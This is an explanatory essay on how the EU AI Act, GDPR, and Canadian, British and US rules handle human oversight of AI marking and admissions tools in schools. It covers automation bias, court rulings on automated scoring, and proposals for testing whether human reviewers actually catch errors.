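Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively". The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable that person to "remain aware" of "automation bias".

Awareness is weak protection. Skitka's students knew that their flight aid was fallible and still missed the errors it made. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also object that the Act places the awareness duty on providers, although automation bias depends partly on the setting where people use a system. A software company cannot control how many essays a teacher must check in an evening. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act should draw on current research about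 automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

Under *Article 26*, the school itself must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A teacher with 120 essays and no time to reread them arguably lacks that support, but the Act sets no minimum time per essay. The school must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think the tool endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities.

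Pupils and applicants must be told when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. This duty would have made a difference in Wisconsin, where most pupils had never heard of the dropout scores. The school must also inform affected staff and their representatives before using such a system on them. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short. If a mark given in November counts towards a final grade in June, the log could be gone by the time the pupil appeals.

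Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. According to Recital 96, this duty also covers private bodies that provide public services such as education. The school would have to describe who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, how people will oversee the tool and how pupils can complain. It would then send the results to the national authority that supervises AI. The school only has to describe human oversight, so it could meet this requirement without knowing how many wrong marks its teachers catch.

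Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. In the example of the teacher who would have given an essay 8 but gave it 7 after seeing an AI's 6, the school would have to disclose the 6 and give the main reasons for the 7 if the right applied. One essay mark may not affect a student significantly enough, but being refused a place at the school probably would.

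The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. The pupil with the 7 would find that difficult, because the school's explanation could not show that the teacher would have given an 8 without the AI unless the teacher had recorded a mark first. The Act does not require teachers to do that. Article 86 also gives the pupil no right to a new mark, so the pupil would still depend on the school's ordinary appeals process.

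### Which duties apply in December 2026

Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Supporting staff's AI literacy | Already applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
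| Human oversight, deployers' duties and the rights assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for public authorities' systems already on the market | By 2 August 2030 |
| Right to an explanation | Not expressly postponed, but of doubtful use before the other duties apply |

The last deadline for public authorities could matter most to schools. If a marking tool goes on the market before 2 December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, a school using it has until August 2030 to comply. The deadline depends on when the first copy of that model was sold, so a school that buys the same unchanged tool in 2029 would apparently also have until August 2030. A pupil who began a four-year course in September 2026 could finish it before the oversight rules applied to the tool. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline says the law takes full effect in 2028, which is two years too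 early for these systems.

It is less clear when the right to an explanation starts. The Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), which predates the amendment, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. The amendment postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. A pupil could therefore argue that the right already exists. But the rule that makes a system high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. The amended Act also largely exempts systems on the market before that rule applies, including every system in use today. For now, a school would have a strong case for refusing to give an explanation under Article 86.

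The AI literacy duty does apply to the school, but it has become easier to meet. The school originally had to ensure, as far as it could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. It now has to take measures to support their AI literacy, but does not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. One training session might be enough, even if it does not help teachers spot wrong marks.

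The amendment also lets deployers, exceptionally and under strict safeguards, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect bias in an AI system, if no other data would do. The Dutch student finance agency could have used such a power. An agency with a legal basis for checking has less excuse for missing a disparity for a decade, although deployers have no duty to run such checks.

### When a score counts as the decision

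Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given pupils some protection since 2018. It restricts decisions that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects, whether they are made by AI or a simple formula. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. A public school would normally need such a law.

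An agency could try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve every output. European data protection authorities rejected this in guidelines from 2018. Under the guidelines, a review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. A teacher who clicks "accept" on 30 marks without opening an essay would not meet that standard.

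The EU's Court of Justice went further in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay loans and passed the scores to banks. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a figure and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

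Otherwise, the court reasoned, people would have no effective protection. The bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score because it had not made the final decision. Houston's teachers were in a similar position when their district relied on scores that only its vendor could explain.

The ruling gives no figure for how often a reviewer must follow a score before they are drawing strongly on it, and a high rate of agreement does not settle the question. Suppose staff at two schools each reject 97 of every 100 applicants whom a tool ranks low. Without the tool, staff at the first school would have rejected 95 of them and staff at the second 60. The tool changed 2 decisions at the first school and 37 at the second, although both schools' records show 97% agreement. To prove that its reviewers are independent, a school could have them assess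 a random sample of applicants without the ranking.

The case also involved two organisations, one producing the score and one using it, so it is less certain to apply to a school that runs its own tool. Even there, a reviewer in name only would fail the older test.

People subject to a solely automated decision are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court explained what this means in February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the agency had actually used her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough. It might be enough to show how different data would have changed the result, for example by telling a rejected applicant that a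 mathematics mark 3 points higher would have put them above the cut-off.

The agency had refused to reveal more, citing trade secrets. The court ruled that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This is better for the person affected than the outcome in Houston, where the judge was willing to overturn the dismissal policy but not to make the vendor disclose its code.

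The two sets of rules leave a gap for now. If a teacher actually reads the essay, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the pupil may lose the GDPR's right to an explanation of the AI's logic. The AI may still have harmed the pupil, since the Greek teachers corrected only part of an AI's error even with the evidence in front of them. Article 86 of the AI Act would fill much of this gap because it also covers decisions that involve a person. But AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that the article's practical effect may be limited, partly because it covers only high-risk systems.

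### Rules in Canada, Britain and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making avoids the problem of nominal reviewers by covering systems that assist a decision-maker as well as those that replace one. It has bound federal departments since 2019. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire that places it at one of four impact levels:

| Level | Likely effect | Who can decide | Explanation to the person |
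|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, and brief | The system | A general explanation of common results |
| II | Moderate and short-term | The system | On request, after a refusal |
| III | High and hard to reverse | A person must make the final decision | With every refusal |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | A person must make the final decision | With every refusal |

Scaling the duties this way saves effort on minor decisions. Giving reasons automatically at the higher levels also helps people who do not know they can ask, a problem that skewed requests for rescoring in Texas. But requiring a person to make the most serious decisions does not guarantee better ones. The directive does not cover ordinary public schools, which the provinces run.

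Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rule on automated decisions. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to make most significant decisions entirely by machine. They must tell the people affected about the decision, let them make their case, and give them a way to contest it and have a person intervene. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

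The British law also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". A school that uses a nominal reviewer must therefore still give the pupil those safeguards. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so they could strengthen or weaken the protection without a new Act. Exam boards in England also cannot use AI as the sole marker.

In the United States, a White House budget office memorandum from April 2025, M-25-21, sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. It treats AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and provide human oversight. People should have access to human review and an appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply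 and must stop using systems that don't meet the requirements, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

The phrase "principal basis" has the same problem as "solely", because an agency can claim that its official relied mainly on something else. When DOGE cancelled the humanities grants, Justin Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step". A definition based on whether the AI could have changed the outcome would be harder to evade.

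The memorandum does not bind state agencies or schools. Spatola notes that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana have introduced their own rules for public bodies, such as inventories of AI systems, impact assessments and human review. Montana's 2025 law, for example, requires a responsible person to review AI recommendations that could affect someone's rights, and allows the reviewer to reject them.

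J.B. Branch's *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that states require impact assessments before school districts use high-risk AI. Branch also notes that civil rights laws may already apply to AI that affects discipline or eligibility. A pupil could therefore challenge a discriminatory system even in a state with no AI law, but would first have to find out that the school was using it.

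### Do any of these laws require proof that review works?

None of the main laws compared here expressly requires an agency to measure how many wrong recommendations its reviewers catch.

| Rules | Nearest requirement |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | People must be able to oversee the system "effectively" |
| GDPR | Regulators expect a reviewer with real authority who considers all the data |
| British data law | Human involvement must be "meaningful" |
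| Canadian directive | Departments must test for bias and monitor results |
| US federal memorandum | Testing must reflect expected real-world outcomes |

The American requirement may come closest, because real-world outcomes depend on how staff respond to a system. An agency that tested only the software would know little about the decisions people make with it. A court could also read "effectively" in the EU's Article 14 as requiring evidence. A provider could reply that its duty is to make effective oversight possible, and that the school is responsible for whether teachers carry it out.

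The final version of the EU's AI Act does not require randomised trials of human oversight. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine had proposed them while the Act was still a draft, as part of the approval process for high-risk systems. The trials would test whether people could use a system's good advice and reject its bad advice. The article argued that if oversight could not prevent a system's biases, nobody should use the system in that form. It cited an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

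### Ben Green's case against oversight duties

Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules like these can do more harm than having no oversight rule. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required that officials be able to override the algorithm, and others required officials' involvement to be meaningful. Green concluded that all three approaches rely on oversight that, according to the evidence, people mostly cannot provide.

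The first harm is that requiring human review legitimises systems an agency should not use. Suppose a school board hears that an admissions tool ranks some good applicants too low. If the law required the tool to be accurate and fair, the board would have to fix it or drop it. If the law only requires human review, the board can buy the tool anyway and say that staff will catch its mistakes. If staff do not catch them, the law has made it easier to adopt a harmful system.

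The second harm is that blame moves to front-line staff, who may be the easiest to blame even though they have the least control over the system. When an applicant complains, the vendor can say that its tool only made a recommendation, and the board can point to the employee who approved it. That employee did not choose the tool or set the workload, and had no access to the tool's code.

Green proposes to shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the case before elected or otherwise accountable bodies approved it. Green calls this institutional oversight because it makes the agency responsible for the whole arrangement instead of relying on one employee to correct it.

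The argument about legitimacy is persuasive when an agency offers human review as the answer to a known fault, but less so when other rules limit the fault directly. The AI Act, for example, also requires high-risk systems to meet standards of accuracy and data quality, so a provider cannot lawfully rely on teachers to make up for a careless design. However, those standards are among the postponed duties.

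The law can hold institutions responsible rather than individual staff. The AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, not on the teacher, and requires the school to give the teacher authority and support. Judge McMahon likewise treated ChatGPT's labels as the government's own. But each EU country decides how far public authorities can be fined under the Act, so a school may face little penalty if it ignores the rules.

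### Keeping a person who can hear special circumstances

Another reply to Green is that there are reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), a legal article with the same title as the experiment on social workers, connects human oversight with fairness in three ways. A person can correct bias, answer for the result, and respond with empathy to someone's circumstances.

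A teacher who talks to a pupil who keeps doing badly in assignments may learn of a learning disability, undiagnosed mental health problems, or siblings who need care at home. The teacher can then extend a deadline or arrange another form of assessment. Even software that marked every essay perfectly against the criteria would not cover these decisions, so the teacher would still be needed. Many of the Greek teachers with reservations about AI marking had the same concern.

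Corrêa and colleagues nevertheless find that the AI Act delivers only part of this. They criticise how it divides oversight duties between providers and deployers, and its lack of rules on how organisations should arrange oversight or how long it should last. They accept that reviewers may defer too much or lack the time and knowledge to disagree, but still think human oversight is preferable as an extra safeguard.

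Their example supports a different kind of human involvement from what most of these laws require. The teacher can help because they talked with the pupil. A reviewer who sees only an essay and a suggested mark would never learn about the siblings. To take special circumstances into account, a school needs to tell pupils about the decision, let them speak before it takes effect, and let someone change it. Britain's right to make one's case is closer to this than a rule that an official must approve every output.

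The discretion that lets teachers excuse a pupil with problems at home could also let them make more allowances for pupils they like. The recruiters and bankers in the European experiment favoured some groups even without an AI's advice. A school should therefore record why it made an exception and compare how often different groups receive one.

Keeping a human reviewer is also compatible with Green's demand for evidence. The trial of risk scores in American child protection left supervisors free to ignore the scores and still produced the kind of evidence Green wants, by measuring what happened to the children. The results favoured the system. An agency would need to prove only that decisions made with the system and its reviewers were better than those it would otherwise make.

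Small public bodies could struggle to meet that standard. One school could not plant enough wrong marks to measure precisely how often its teachers catch them. But 40 schools using the same tool could each plant 20 wrong marks, and teachers could check half in the usual way and half after marking the work themselves. That would give 400 wrong marks for each method, enough to detect a fairly large improvement if schools did not differ too much. The education ministry or the tool's provider would be better able to organise this than a head teacher.

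A single trial before launch would not be enough, because reviewers change as they get used to a system. In research that Spatola describes, people relied more over time on AI assistance that gave them direct answers, and they were worse at noticing even obvious errors when it later went wrong. Spatola recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after repeated exposure, and monitoring over-reliance once a system is in use. A school could do such testing by planting a few wrong marks every term.
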